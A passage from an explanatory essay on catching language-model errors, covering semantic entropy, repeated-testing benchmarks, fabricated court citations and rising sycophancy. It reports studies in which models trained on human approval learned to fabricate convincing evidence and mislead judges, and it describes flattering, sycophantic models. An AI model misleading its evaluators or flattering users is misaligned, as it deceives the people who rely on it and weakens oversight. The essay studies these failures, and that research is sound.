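| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The 58.5% in the first row is worse than chance, since each question had only two options. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

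The models also fabricated evidence before training, but it was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. The evidence they fabricated after training was more convincing. For example, the trained model used invented statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the judge wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Better relevance can make a false statement harder to notice, as with the largest model's errors in the dialogue study.

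Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The judges didn't know which version of a model they were reading, never saw a question twice, and spent at least as long on the trained models' output as on the originals'. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task, made more mistakes evaluating the trained models' output. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

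The three-minute time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time, and the judges were wrong about 40% of the time even before the training. People with more time would probably catch more errors, but these judges had the passage to check against, which readers of generated background often lack.

All the models in this experiment had 7 billion parameters, so it shows that training alone can make errors more convincing, but it doesn't test the effect of size. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A direct test of size would give the same raters equally false texts from models of several sizes and count how many they accept.

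Researchers could run such tests cheaply if language models could replace human raters. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tried this with an earlier experiment on how often people rely on a model's answers. The simulated users relied on the answers at very different rates from the human participants. The human data, from only 50 people, were too sparse to settle most of the finer comparisons, but the result does not support replacing people with models.

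### Asking the same question several times

Repetition can expose an error that a single answer hides. A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues described a method based on this idea in *Nature*, called semantic entropy:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Put answers with the same meaning into one group. Two answers belong together if an entailment model finds that each implies the other.
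3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

In its simplest form, the measure is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all the answers mean the same, $H$ is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit.

Suppose three models each say ten times when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The right answer is 1889, and the counts are invented:

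| | "1889" | "1887" | "1899" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.49 bits |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 bits |

Without grouping by meaning, "1889", "in 1889" and "It was finished in 1889" would count as three different answers. A model that used each wording equally often would appear to be guessing, with a spread of 1.58 bits.

The method flags Model B, but it can't tell Model C from Model A. It misses errors that the model makes every time, which can happen when the training text contained the false statement. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method only for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It would catch DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, but it could miss popular myths like those in TruthfulQA. A consistent answer is therefore weak evidence of truth where such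 a myth exists.

Repeating a question can also raise false alarms. If the question has several right answers, such as who wrote a paper with five authors, a model may name a different author each time without making a mistake. Repetition is useless with greedy decoding, because the answer never varies.

### Repeated tests of chatbots

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

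Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer.

Asking the same questions every day helps reveal inconsistent answers, because someone who asks only once might see only the good one. It is less useful for detecting outdated information, which a chatbot can repeat every day. Full Fact could recognize such errors because its staff had written their own benchmark answers. The test used 22 questions about British public life, so the results show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

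*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a much larger Google DeepMind test from November 2026, focuses on repeated testing. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a task. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers compared how often a model succeeds at least once across repeated runs and versions within a family with how often it succeeds every time.

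The top five of the 18 models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once on every family, but on average they succeeded every time on only 85.8% of families. Small error rates add up over repeated attempts, so a model with a 97% chance of being right each time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row if its errors are independent.

Weaker models can look almost as good as the best when only one success in several attempts is required. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including small, fast ones, every model succeeded at least once on 98.5% or more of the families, but the share on which a model succeeded every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A comparison of model sizes that gives credit for one good answer in several could therefore miss most of the difference a user would experience.

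GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. With 136 families, the top score has a standard error of about two points, so small differences between the leaders mean little. The choice of questions may also have affected the ranking. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five older models failed it in four attempts. Two of the five were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's, so this filter may have removed fewer of the questions that are easy for OpenAI's models.

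Because of that filter, the scores also don't measure the failure rate on easy questions in general. They are even weaker evidence about generated knowledge, because 73% of the wrong answers involved seeing what is in a picture.

### Fabricated cases in court

Court filings record errors that users failed to notice. In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the later incidents involve people representing themselves.

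Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on fabricated material. It also includes some cases in which the use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. One entry, from October 2025, concerns a lawsuit against United Airlines in which the plaintiff's filings cited five fabricated cases.

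The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small, "all things considered."

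The fall may be smaller than it looks because cases reach the database late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions. That is 232 more than the total Bloomberg Government gave at the end of 2025, so many older cases must have been missing then. The third quarter of 2026 probably has similar gaps, and the fourth is missing cases and has not ended yet.

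A separate British list was still growing quickly. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases on 3 September, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 on 28 October. Some of the additions may also be older decisions that came to light late.

Neither list can give an error rate, because both contain only incidents that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more fabrication, more use of AI or more careful judges. If the share of AI-written filings that cite a fabricated case halved while the number of AI-written filings tripled, the number of filings with fabricated cases would still rise by half.

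Invented cases are also the easiest legal errors to catch, because a search for the name finds nothing. Somebody has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't support an argument. Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's database also records false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated law, but courts probably miss more of these errors than they do invented cases.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026), which set AI agents legal research questions and checked each answer against a list of criteria, gives some idea of how common less obvious faults are. Averaged across models, the share of answers that met every criterion ranged from 14.9% in family law to 44.2% in health law. It was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities and 29.9% on the rest. An answer could fail even if every case it cited was real. It could also fail by leaving something out, so the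 answers that failed did not necessarily contain false statements.

Retrieval doesn't remove the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Fewer invented references, more flattery

A Stanford study reported in November 2026 supports Charlotin's view that the models have improved. Owen Queen and a colleague picked 50 widely cited behaviours of language models, mostly weaknesses, from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original papers' prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) describes the results in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more").

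Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in newer models, after about 16 months on average. The newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses, including sycophancy, had grown.

Reusing old prompts lets researchers compare models from different years, but developers know the famous ones, such as the prompt asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and newer models may have seen the answers in training. Good results on these prompts therefore don't guarantee good results on new ones. Even the best models still got some references wrong when Smith and colleagues asked about obscure topics.

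The Stanford result fits the fall in court cases during 2026. It is also compatible with the steep rise in 2025, because courts rule some time after a filing, the filing may come from an older model than the newest one available, and use of AI has grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases fell while use rose, the rate of fabrication per filing probably fell faster than the number of cases, unless courts became worse at catching it.

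None of this isolates the effect of size. For example, a model that can look up references may stop fabricating them without having memorized any more than before.

Growing sycophancy could make the remaining errors harder for users to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. The company concluded that it had relied too much on users' immediate likes and dislikes in training. That kind of feedback led Wen and colleagues' models to argue convincingly for wrong answers. Someone without a lawyer who asks for cases supporting a weak argument may now get real cases that don't support it, along with praise for the argument.
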